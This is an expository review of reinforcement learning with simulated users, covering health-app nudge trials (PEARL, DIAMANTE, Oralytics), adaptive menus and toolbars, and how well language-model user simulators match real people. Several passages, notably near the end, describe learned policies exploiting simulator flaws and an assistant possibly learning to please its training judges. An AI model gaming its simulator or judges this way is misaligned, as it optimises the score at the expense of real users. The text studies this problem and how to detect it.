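Health apps usually choose messages with a bandit algorithm, a simple form of reinforcement learning that considers only the reward following the current choice. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to zero in the Q-learning formula for the booking line. The name comes from the problem of choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. A *contextual* bandit bases its estimates on the situation, such as the day of the week or how far the person walked yesterday.

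A bandit also has to try messages other than the one with the best record. It can do this with the ε-greedy method or with Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for the effect of each message, draws one value from each, and sends the message with the highest draw, so it explores more where the effects are less certain.

Suppose encouragement seems to add 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 50, and a planning tip seems to add 60, with a standard deviation of 80. The tip will have the higher draw about 34% of the time, and the app will send it in those cases. If more data reduce both standard deviations to 20 without changing the averages, the app will send the tip only about 8% of the time.

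An algorithm that chooses a health app's messages can learn directly from users, because a step counter supplies the reward within a day and people can ignore a badly chosen message. Many users can also train the same policy. If 2,000 people each receive one message a day for 60 days, the algorithm can learn from the results of 120,000 choices, an average of 10,000 for each of 12 options.

### Nudges for Fitbit users

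*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports on PEARL, a 60-day trial that randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States to four groups. One group received no nudges, and users in the other three received one short message a day from the same library of about 155. Each message had one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and arrived at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., so there were 12 combinations of theme and time.

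One group received random nudges. Another received nudges chosen by a fixed rule, based on a survey from the start of the trial. The rule gave each theme a "barrier score" of 5 minus the participant's rating, then drew a theme each day with probability proportional to its score. If someone rates three themes 4, two themes 3 and one theme 2, the barrier scores are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the theme rated 2 gets 30% of the nudges, compared with 17% under random choice. The rule also favoured the participant's preferred time of day, but did not use any data on what the participant did afterwards.

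For the remaining group, a contextual bandit predicted how each option would change a person's steps over the next 24 hours, compared with their usual level before the trial. Its inputs included the survey answers, recent steps and reactions to earlier nudges, and it updated its predictions every week using data from the whole group. About 70% to 80% of the time it sent the option it predicted would work best, and otherwise it chose at random. The published formula reverses these proportions, but that contradicts the paper's explanation that a lower setting means more exploration.

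The preprint, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), gives the differences in daily steps for the 7,711 people in the analysis:

| Learned nudges compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | +296 (p = 0.0002) | +210 (p = 0.012) |
| Random nudges | +218 (p = 0.005) | +147 (p = 0.076) |
| Fixed rule | +238 (p = 0.002) | +135 (p = 0.098) |

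Walking 238 steps takes two or three minutes. The team had chosen month 2 for its main test, and none of the four primary comparisons was significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value for learned nudges against the fixed rule was 0.195. The month 2 result is compatible with anything from about 25 fewer steps a day to 295 more. Lee and colleagues conclude that the adaptive approach outperformed static rules, which is true of the first month but uncertain for the second. The learned nudges' lead over the rule shrank while the algorithm was gathering data, perhaps because people tired of the nudges, or perhaps by chance.

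The analysis left out 43% of the participants, who either did not meet the entry criteria or had too little step data. It kept the same share of the learned and fixed groups (58.6%), so different dropout rates do not explain the result. The no-nudge group's steps rose by about 430 a day in the first month, more than any difference between groups. Without that group, much of this increase would have looked like an effect of the nudges in a before-and-after comparison.

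People also noticed a difference between the policies, which dialogue users rarely did. In the exit survey, which only 28% of participants answered, 37% of respondents in the learned group rated the nudges' customisation and relevance favourably, compared with 24.5% in the fixed group and 26.7% in the random group.

### Why the fixed rule gained nothing

The fixed group walked 20 fewer steps a day than the random group in month 1 and 12 more in month 2, but neither difference was significant. One reason may be that the rule tailored messages only mildly, as in the example of 30% against 17%. It also sent many nudges about physical opportunities, the theme users disliked most. Their comments suggested that these messages often wrongly assumed there were pavements or stairs nearby.

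The learned policy sent 10% more nudges about people's ability to exercise than the random policy, and 7% more in the later time slot. Users liked the ability theme best. A designer could turn these preferences into a fixed rule for everyone, or write a rule that stops sending a theme after a few thumbs-down ratings. PEARL tested neither rule, so it can't show whether the gain came from learning, from using recent behaviour, or from finding messages that suit most people. Earlier steps, weight and age influenced the learned model most, but they may mainly predict how much a person walks regardless of the message.

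The fixed rule's failure also casts doubt on an assumption in an early simulation study. *The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support* predicted that learned text messages would improve patients' adherence to their medication by 5 to 14 percentage points over existing approaches. The researchers assumed that a message helps only if it addresses the patient's own barrier, such as forgetfulness or worry about side effects. PEARL's rule used a similar idea for exercise and produced no benefit. Exercise differs from taking pills, and people may misreport their barriers, but a simulator built on this assumption will always show a benefit from matching messages to barriers well.

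### Trials that compared learning with random messages

In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) report larger gains from DIAMANTE, a trial of 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. For 24 weeks, one group received daily text messages chosen by a Thompson-sampling bandit, another received randomly chosen daily messages, and a control group received only a weekly question about mood. According to the fitted trends, daily steps rose by 606 (19%) in the learned group, 59 (1.6%) in the random group and 136 (3.9%) in the control group.

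Most of that contrast comes from where the groups started:

| Group | Estimated steps at the start | Estimated steps at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learned messages | 3,197 | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 3,616 |

By the end, the learned group walked only about 46 more steps a day than the random group. The starting differences were not statistically significant, but a group that starts low by chance will tend to rise anyway. The statistical model also included a separate starting level for each person but not a separate trend, which tends to make differences in trends look more certain than they are. Among the 105 people recruited online, the trends did not differ significantly between groups.

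Based on the reported percentages, the learned group also received about 18% more messages, because the bandit chose the "no message" option much less often than random selection did. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from sending more messages rather than choosing better ones. An earlier trial, described in *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes* (Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues, 2017), had a similar problem. Its 27 patients received either messages from a learning system, as often as daily, or a fixed weekly reminder.

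In a larger trial, some of the DIAMANTE researchers randomly assigned 1,121 adults to messages chosen by reinforcement learning, messages chosen at random, or mood monitoring alone for 60 days (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025, *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*). Symptoms of depression fell by 25% and anxiety by 24% across the groups, but depression scores did not differ statistically significantly between them.

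### Choosing the algorithm before the trial

Researchers often need a simulator to design an algorithm, even one that can learn from users. They have to decide in advance what counts as a reward, how much the algorithm explores and whether all users share one policy. A small trial lets them test only one design, so they fit a simulator to pilot data and use it to compare the candidate designs.

The value of the pilot data depends on what the app did during the pilot. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a 42-day pilot of HeartSteps, an app that suggests physical activity, with 37 adults. Five times a day, the app randomly either sent each person a suggestion, with a 30% chance, or sent nothing. The records therefore show how similar situations turned out with and without a suggestion. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) explains that the designers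 of Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth, started with only 28 days of brushing records from 32 people who received no messages. Those records could show how people normally brushed but not how they would respond to a prompt.

The Oralytics team used simulators to decide whether to use one learned policy for everyone or a separate one for each person. A separate policy would have little data to learn from, because each person would provide only 140 decisions. The shared policy did better in every version of the simulation, so the team used it in a 70-day trial with 79 dental patients. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeats the comparison in a new simulator built from the trial's data. The shared policy again did better, but only slightly, with an average brushing score of 69.7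 seconds against 69.4 for separate policies.

Agreement between the simulators supports the design choice, but it does not show that the prompts improved brushing or that the learning algorithm beat a fixed rule. Every participant had the same learning algorithm, and the paper leaves the main health results to a separate analysis. The team also used a resampling test from *Did we personalize?* (2023) and found that some of the apparent learning was probably due to chance. The service failed on several days, and the app used a stored schedule or random choices instead.

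HeartSteps researchers used the same approach to prepare for a harder problem. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of ADAPT, a nine-month trial scheduled to begin in autumn 2026. About 75 cardiac rehabilitation patients will receive learned suggestions meant to improve how they feel about exercise. A weekly survey measures this, so 12 decisions share one reward. A suggestion may also help this week but annoy the patient and lower the score a week later. A bandit that maximised the next day's steps would not account for that later drop.

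The researchers fitted a simulator to 28 pilot participants and compared five learning algorithms with sending suggestions at random half the time. The only algorithm that beat random sending used a second model to divide each weekly score among the 12 decisions, based on what followed each one, such as steps in the next four hours. Its advantage was small until the researchers strengthened the simulated link from suggestions to steps and from steps to feelings, the link this algorithm uses. They chose it for the trial, where its success will depend on whether real patients respond that way.

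The simulator passed a basic check. For the average participant, 90% to 98% of the pilot measurements fell within its 95% ranges, depending on the measure. But the same measurements had helped to fit the simulator, and wide ranges can contain most measurements even if a simulator is inaccurate. The check is also weak evidence that the simulator correctly predicts the response to a suggestion, and the comparison between algorithms depends on that prediction.

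### A toolbar that learned from a simulated user

Interface researchers often train their systems on simulated users because records of people using a new interface do not yet exist. In *MARLUI*, Langerak, Christen and colleagues (2022) trained two policies together. One simulated a user changing a video-game character's clothes and accessories to match a picture. The other chose which three items to show on a toolbar, without access to the picture. Both received the same reward for finishing the task quickly and accurately.

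The simulated user learned which button to press, while established formulas for human movement and decision-making determined how long each press took. The toolbar policy learned patterns in the simulated user's choices. For instance, when the simulated user chose glasses over a blue backpack, the toolbar offered the backpack again later.

Twelve people then did the task in virtual reality with four versions of the toolbar. The static version showed one category at a time, always in the same order. Two others predicted the next choice with standard supervised learning methods, a support vector machine and a Bayes classifier, trained on more than 3,000 recorded actions by six other people.

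| Toolbar | Learned from | Actions per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing | 6.19 | 12.6 |
| MARLUI | Simulated user | 4.23 | 12.8 |
| Support vector machine | Recordings of people | 4.40 | 12.8 |
| Bayes classifier | Recordings of people | 4.12 | 11.8 |

MARLUI's policy needed significantly fewer actions than the static toolbar and about as many as the versions trained on recordings. Training in simulation therefore avoided collecting data but didn't produce a better toolbar than training on recordings. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed modest differences between the learned versions.

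The policy saved clicks but not time. Dividing average time by average number of actions gives about 3.0 seconds per action with MARLUI and 2.0 with the static toolbar. Langerak and colleagues suggest that people had learned the static order, so they could find items without searching. Their simulated user had no such familiarity to lose, so its reward did not penalise constant changes to the toolbar for disrupting it. Since the training reward did include time, this is a plausible case of the sim-to-real gap.

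None of the four versions used a hand-written adaptive rule, such as filling the toolbar with items from categories the user had not yet changed.

### Menus that move their items

*Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Todi, Bailly and colleagues, 2021) included an adaptive rule that rearranged a menu by how often the user clicked each item. The paper's own system plans several changes ahead by simulating how long a person would take to find each item after each change. It can also leave the menu alone. The simulation covers people who read from the top, look for groups of related items, or remember where an item was.

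Planning matters because moving a menu item can slow users down at first even if it saves them time later. Suppose a user takes 0.1 seconds to read each familiar item, and "Print" is fifth in the menu. Moving it to the top saves 0.4 seconds each time the user wants it, but pushes the four items above it down one place. Under the team's model of top-down search, a user who doesn't find an item where they expect it pauses, then reads on more slowly. If the pause takes 0.5 seconds and reading the next item takes 0.4, each displaced item initially takes 0.9 seconds longer to find. The move saves time at first only if the user chooses "Print" more than 2.25 times as often as the other four items combined. Once the user has learned the new order, each displaced item takes only 0.1 seconds longer to find, so the move saves time if the user chooses "Print" more than a quarter as often as the other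 four combined.

Eighteen people made 6,480 selections from 15-item menus. They took an average of 2,162 milliseconds per selection with the planner, 2,298 with the frequency rule and 2,283 with a static menu. The planner was significantly faster than both, while the frequency rule was no faster than the static menu. Beyond the top three items, people were 344 milliseconds slower with the frequency rule than with the planner. Participants said the rule's reordering confused them and kept them from remembering where items were.

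A simple rule could avoid some of this confusion by copying the most-used items into a separate section at the top and leaving the rest in place. The researchers left such split menus for future work. Their menus also started in random order, and participants complained that related items were not together in the static version. The planner had information about which items were related and could group them, whereas the rule used only clicks. Some of the planner's advantage may therefore have come from grouping items that a competent designer would have grouped from the start.

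The result is also weak evidence that learning from data helps. The planner's models of search and memory came from earlier research, and the neural network that speeds up planning learned from simulations with those models. Like model-predictive control in video streaming, the system mainly plans with a model that people specified. Unlike the frequency rule, it also estimates how much a change will disrupt the user.

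More recent studies do not always use a stronger baseline. *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (2025) compares learned adaptation with an interface that does not adapt.

### Why messages are easier to learn from than layouts

| | Health messages | Adaptive interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the result | A day for steps, a week for feelings about exercise, months or years for health | Seconds for one selection, several sessions for relearning a layout |
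| Cost of a wrong action | Usually one unhelpful message, but annoyance can build up | Slower use until the person learns the new layout |
| Best hand-written rule in these trials | Fixed odds from an initial survey | Frequent items move up the menu |

Interfaces produce results much faster than health apps, which helps when learning from real users, but experimenting with a layout changes what the researchers are trying to measure. PEARL's bandit could send a random nudge on a quarter of days and still learn what followed each one. A menu that rearranged itself at random a quarter of the time would prevent people from learning any layout, so the results would be weak evidence of how a stable menu would perform. Simulation avoids this problem only if the simulated user remembers the old layout, as Todi and colleagues' did and MARLUI's did not.

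In health apps, the quickest reward is only a proxy for the real goal. An extra walk today matters little if the person turns off notifications next month. An algorithm can learn quickly from daily steps, or it can aim for lasting change and wait much longer for each piece of evidence. ADAPT aims for lasting change, and in its simulator most of the learning algorithms did no better than choosing at random.

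## How closely must simulated users match real ones?

MARLUI's simulated user had no memory of where items used to be on the toolbar, and that one omission may explain why the policy saved clicks but not time. Many other differences between simulated and real users do no harm. Researchers have three ways of testing whether a simulator is accurate enough:

- *Resemblance:* do simulated users respond as real ones do?
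- *Prediction:* given two existing policies, does the simulator favour the one that people prefer?
- *Training:* do people prefer a policy that learned from the simulator to the alternatives?

A simulator can closely resemble real users and still rank policies in the wrong order. In the earlier booking example, the rule beats the learned policy only because real callers sometimes hang up. A simulator that speaks only in sentences copied from real callers but never hangs up would score well on resemblance, yet it would rank the learned policy higher. If a simulator hung up at the right rate, it would rank the rule higher even if its messages were stiff and over-polite.

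Suppose the stiff callers also accept any destination the system guesses. Neither policy guesses, so the comparison between them is still correct. But training tries thousands of policies, and it would soon find one that guesses the destination instead of asking. Training therefore requires the most from a simulator, which has to be accurate for every policy the algorithm might try.

### Simulated customers make the job too easy

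In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people, who chatted with the same agent, GPT-5.2, in 165 airline and retail tasks. Three separate groups covered all the tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers.

To compare the models with people, the researchers built the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100:

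- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages
- how much information the customer gives, and how early
- clarification, such as questions and expressions of doubt
- reactions to errors, such as frustration or a change of approach
- outcomes, meaning how closely the agent's success rate matches its rate with people
- ratings, meaning how closely the simulator's survey answers about the agent match people's answers

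The first four scores average simple rates. If a rate is M for the simulator and H for people, it scores

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, for a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of people's messages and 1% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 7. To compare outcomes, the researchers sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels and averaged the gap in success rates across the levels. Without the sorting, a simulator that made easy tasks too hard and hard tasks too easy could appear accurate.

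Groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. In one task, an agent asked a customer for a name and ZIP code. The participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." GPT-4o finished the task in three turns and the participant in eight.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models simulating customers, reaching 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers who volunteer everything at the start and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes. But the benchmark's measure of success is doubtful, because it checks only whether the database ends up in the expected state. Participants thought 71% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded.

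The index gives style as much weight as outcomes, so a low score doesn't always mean misleading results. GPT-4o scored 71.2, 21.5 points below the human figure. Style accounts for about 9 of those points and outcomes for about a quarter of a point. GPT-4o's average gap in success rates was 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 between groups of participants.

Asking a model to act more like a person did not reliably help. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks it became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

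Four models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, lower than most general-purpose models. With these four, the agent succeeded less often than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following a detailed customer script. UserLM-8b, the simulator that Naous and colleagues trained on ChatGPT conversations, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. More varied training can help with at least part of the problem. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model of similar size on 21.4 million human interactions. It scored 93.2 for reactions to errors, compared with 93.5 for people.

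The participants were also playing a role, and someone who had really missed a flight might be less patient. The researchers kept only the conversations that passed screening by a language model. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, including six a researcher had considered acceptable. If the screening removed people who behaved unusually, real customers vary even more than the study suggests. Since participants talked to only one agent, the study can't show whether the simulators would rank two agents wrongly.

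### Do simulated users vary as much as real ones?

A simulator can match people's average behaviour and still leave out whole groups of users. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, looked for such omissions in 24 simulators. They used 5,000 real coding conversations and 5,000 real writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Each simulator received the goals of the same users and held its own conversations. The comparison had three steps:

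1. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, covering requests, responses, background information, style and the function of each message.
2. A second model turned each description into a list of numbers, and an algorithm sorted these into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
3. The researchers compared the share of real conversations in each cluster, P, with the share of simulated ones, Q.

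Their main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M as the average of P and Q, it is

JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

summed over the clusters. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it rises both when simulated users lack a common behaviour and when they show one that real users rarely do.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
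| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion (trained to imitate people) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b (trained to imitate people) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Every simulator was far from real users, and larger models were not consistently closer. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reproduce terse and commanding users and added too many greetings and thanks. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the divergence to 0.226 for coding and 0.459 for writing, because each covered some behaviour that the other lacked.

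Differences between the assistants may explain some of the gap. The real users talked to versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users talked to a newer model, Qwen3.5, which may have given them fewer reasons to complain. The comparison between simulators is more reliable because they all talked to the same assistant. UserLM-8b's result is also uncertain because its training data overlap with the test conversations.

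HumanLM-opinion was among the closest simulators on coding here, but its User-Sim Index of 46.9 was far below that of any general-purpose model in the other paper's main results. A τ-bench customer has to keep to a script with names and order numbers, while a WildChat user has only a general goal, so a simulator that improvises like a person does much better on WildChat.

### Predicting which coding agent a user would prefer

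To compare two policies using recorded conversations, a simulator has to predict how a user would have reacted to behavior that isn't in the recordings. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built such a simulator from recordings of programmers working with coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software. Resending the programmer's messages to a new agent doesn't work, because they respond to what the old agent did. For example, a complaint that the old agent saved a change too early makes no sense if the new agent waited.

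Their simulator lists what the programmer wanted, what would satisfy each request and what caused the programmer to raise it. After each of the new agent's turns, a language model checks these conditions, and the simulator decides which requests or objections now apply. For example, it objects to an early save only if one occurs.

Kim and colleagues tested it on 89 recorded sessions in which the programmer had objected to something. They replayed each session with one agent instructed to repeat the actions that had drawn objections and another instructed to avoid them. A faithful simulator should favour the agent that avoids them. The score for each replay was

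share of goals met × (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1)

where the messages are those that the user sent after the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals and the real programmer sent five such messages, the score is 1.2 when the simulated programmer needs three and 0.6 when it needs seven.

| Simulator | How it works | Similarity to recorded replies (0–100) | Comparisons won by the agent that avoids objections |
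|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | Receives a list of goals | 25.6 | 55.1% |
| SWE-Interact | Reveals one requirement at a time | 33.2 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | Chooses when to send recorded messages | 45.9 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | Tracks goals and the reasons for objections | 49.1 | 66.3% |

Only SWE-WhatIf favoured the better-behaved agent significantly more often than chance. SWE-Together's replies were almost as similar to the real ones, but it barely distinguished between the agents. When an agent departed from the recording, SWE-Together often had no suitable message and let the agent continue. In 96% of its replays, it let the agent continue at least once where the real programmer had stepped in, compared with 6% for SWE-WhatIf. Testing similarity on the original recordings does not reveal this weakness because the recorded messages always fit there.

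No programmer used both agents in this test, so the researchers inferred which one programmers would prefer. It is reasonable to assume that people prefer an agent that avoids behavior they objected to, but two agents usually differ in less obvious ways. The researchers also compared each simulator only with chance, not with the other simulators.

They matched real preferences more closely when they ranked five language models as coding agents. Their ranking agreed with Agent Arena's, which is based on real users' sessions, on nine of the ten pairs of models. SWE-Together's published ranking agreed on eight, so the advantage is a single pair.

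### A forecast that the launch confirmed

YouTube Music asks new users to pick artists they like and uses a policy to choose which artists to show next. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) used a fitted simulator to forecast a new policy's effect, then compared the forecast with what happened after launch.

New users have no listening history, so the researchers fitted the simulator to people who had already joined. They assumed that each person's true tastes were the artists they played most in their first weeks. One neural network learned to generate realistic sets of tastes. Another learned to predict whether a person with those tastes would select or skip each artist, and when that person would stop. The existing policy was a heuristic, while the new one prioritized artists that a learned model predicted the user would select.

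| | Users | Change in artists selected (95% interval) | Change in artists shown (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the results after launch than the live experiment did, but the live experiment was too small to measure such slight changes. The simulation's narrower interval can mislead because it covers only chance variation between simulated users, not errors in the simulator. The figures after launch are also valid only if new users' behaviour did not change for other reasons.

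Hsu and colleagues also used the simulator to pick the best of three policy variants. They forecast that its selection rate would be 1.15% higher than that of the policy they had just launched, and a live experiment then measured a gain of 2.06%.

Three settings of a later policy ranked in the same order in the simulator as in a large live experiment by number of artists selected, but not by number of artists shown. A random ranking of three settings would match the live order one time in six, and the differences in the live experiment were smaller than their margins of error.

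Hsu and colleagues attribute their success partly to the fact that the new policy was not radically different from the one that produced the data. A simulator makes many of the same errors when it evaluates similar policies, so those errors largely cancel when the policies are compared. This would not hold for a policy that behaved in an entirely new way.

### Training the same assistant with different simulated users

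*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports the most direct test of how the simulator affects training, the experiment described earlier in which only the simulator varied. The assistants were small, with 3 billion parameters. In the main experiment, every simulator used the same 14-billion-parameter model, either prompted to play a user or further trained on the user messages in WildChat. Conversations lasted up to five turns.

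The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic they chose from a list. Each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked the better one and continued from there for at least five turns. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

| Comparison | Share won, counting ties as half (95% interval) |
|---|---|
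| Trained with the role-play simulator, against untrained | 50.6% (46.5 to 54.9) |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% (54.3 to 61.8) |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against trained with the role-play simulator | 57.3% (53.4 to 61.1) |

Training with the role-play simulator therefore didn't measurably benefit people, while training with the fitted one helped modestly. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fitted simulator as more personal and attentive to context, but some preferred the other assistants when they wanted something short. Because both assistants continued from whichever reply the person had chosen, the results show which next reply people preferred, not which assistant would have produced the better text on its own.

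The researchers also tested each assistant on simulators it had not trained with. The table shows the average score out of 100 from the judges used in training.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with role-play and real opening messages | Trained with role-play and personas | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
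| Role-play with real opening messages | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fitted to later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When the assistant trained with plain role-play was tested with its own simulator, it scored almost as high as the one trained with the fitted simulator. It scored 9.6 points lower when tested with the fitted simulator. The next section discusses this kind of cross-simulator evaluation as a way to detect simulator exploitation.

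Even the fitted simulators overestimated the assistant trained with plain role-play. It scored about 12 points higher than the untrained assistant with either fitted simulator, yet people had no clear preference between the two assistants. The same judges scored both the training and these tests, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses they rate highly. The fitted simulators ranked the three assistants in an order consistent with people's choices, but the score differences were a poor guide to how much difference people would notice.

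### Larger role-play models did not help

More elaborate role-play did help on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations that the researchers had kept out of training. Each conversation has its own checklist for judging the reply. The untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of the checklist items. Training raised this to 53.6% with plain role-play, 57.7% with personas and 61.5% with the fitted simulator.

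Making the role-play model larger did not significantly improve results. Assistants trained with personas satisfied 57.5% of the items when a newer 14-billion-parameter model played the user, and 59.2% when a 32-billion-parameter model did. Larger fitted simulators did help, with assistants satisfying 60.7% of the items at 7 billion parameters, 61.5% at 14 billion and 64.8% at 32 billion. The researchers suggest that a stronger role-play model writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical user, whereas a larger fitted model more accurately learns the range of messages real users send.

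The gains were largest in creative writing. The fitted simulator and the plain role-play simulator did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on how the assistant handles the user.

These results may understate how well role-play can work. People tested only the plainest version, not the one with personas, which did better on WildBench. The largest role-play model had 32 billion parameters, and much larger models might do better. WildBench also draws on the same population of ChatGPT users as the fitted simulator's training data, which may favour that simulator. The people in the writing study came from elsewhere, so their preference for the assistant trained with the fitted simulator is stronger evidence than the WildBench results.

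The baseline in this study was the untrained assistant, not a rule, so the 58.1% result does not show whether simple instructions, such as asking about the intended reader before drafting, would have served people just as well.

### An earlier test with restaurant callers

Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, ran a similar experiment on a telephone system that recommends restaurants. They fitted a neural network to 1,609 recorded dialogues. At each turn, the network received the caller's goal and the dialogue history and generated the caller's next sentence. The goal could change if no restaurant matched it. They compared this Neural User Simulator with a hand-written, agenda-based simulator by training five policies on each.

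On average, policies trained on the fitted simulator succeeded in 96.6% of dialogues with that simulator and 94.0% with the agenda-based one. Policies trained on the agenda-based simulator succeeded in 99.5% of dialogues with it but only 45.5% with the fitted one.

The researchers then tested four policies, each in 250 dialogues, with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. From the policies trained on each simulator, they picked the one that had done best on the fitted simulator and the one that had done best on the agenda-based simulator.

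| Trained on | Did best on | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted simulator | Fitted simulator | 91.8% |
| Fitted simulator | Agenda-based simulator | 93.4% |
| Agenda-based simulator | Fitted simulator | 90.0% |
| Agenda-based simulator | Agenda-based simulator | 88.5% |

Both policies trained on the fitted simulator did better than both of the others. Their combined success rate was 92.6%, against about 89.3% for the other two, a difference just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). As with the writing assistants, the fitted simulator got the order right but exaggerated the difference. The policies in the first and third rows had success rates of 98.0% and 71.5% in the simulator but were less than two points apart with people.

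The fitted simulator also had flaws that policies could learn to exploit. When Kreyssig and colleagues extended training on it from 1,000 to 4,000 dialogues, the policies' average success rate when tested with the agenda-based simulator fell from 97.3% to 94.0%. This study, too, compared learned policies only with each other, not with a hand-written policy.

### Does resemblance predict usefulness?

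Resemblance is easy to measure, and it sometimes predicts the results of the other two tests. Among the fitted simulators in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators*, the larger ones predicted real users' messages better and also produced better assistants. But several other results suggest that closer resemblance does not reliably predict better results on those tests.

People can rate a simulated user highly for the wrong qualities. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, asked people to rate dialogues from six simulated restaurant customers. Raters gave the highest overall score, 4.74, to a simulator that filled in sentence templates. A version that reused sentences from recorded users scored 4.01, although raters found its language much more varied (4.3 against 2.6). A policy trained only with the template-based simulator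 would get less practice with the many ways people phrase a request.

Making a simulator seem more human can make its results less accurate. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several ways of giving simulated customers a personality, using 483 human conversations from the User-Sim Index study. With GPT-5.4 mini as the customer, a method called PPol produced the conversations that a language-model judge found hardest to tell from real ones. But the agent's success rate with PPol's customers differed from its rate with people by 22 percentage points, compared with 9 points when GPT-5.4 mini had no personality.

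Kantharuban and Mueller suggest that a personality can change how difficult or cooperative a customer is. Their method imitates how particular people behaved in recorded conversations. With one of three language models, it matched real success rates better than the plain simulator did. All the conversations used the same agent, so the study doesn't test whether more accurate success rates lead to better rankings of agents.

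The task used to score a simulator also matters. UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, but the fitted simulator that trained the better writing assistant was a larger model built with much the same recipe. A developer who chose a simulator for a writing assistant by its score on airline tasks would probably have chosen a role-play model.

How closely simulated users must match real ones depends on the purpose of the simulation. They need to be accurate in the responses that affect one policy more than another, such as leaving, withholding information or objecting to a mistake.

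## How can one tell that a policy exploits its simulator?

A policy that exploits its simulator usually loses its lead over a rule-based controller when the simulated users change. Developers can test for this without recruiting users by running both on other simulators or altered versions of the same one, or by checking them against old records. A lost lead is a sign of overfitting, but to call it exploitation, developers also have to find the simulator error that the policy benefits from, which usually means reading conversations. None of these tests catches every error, because each uses a substitute for real users that may share the training simulator's errors.

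### Testing on a different simulator

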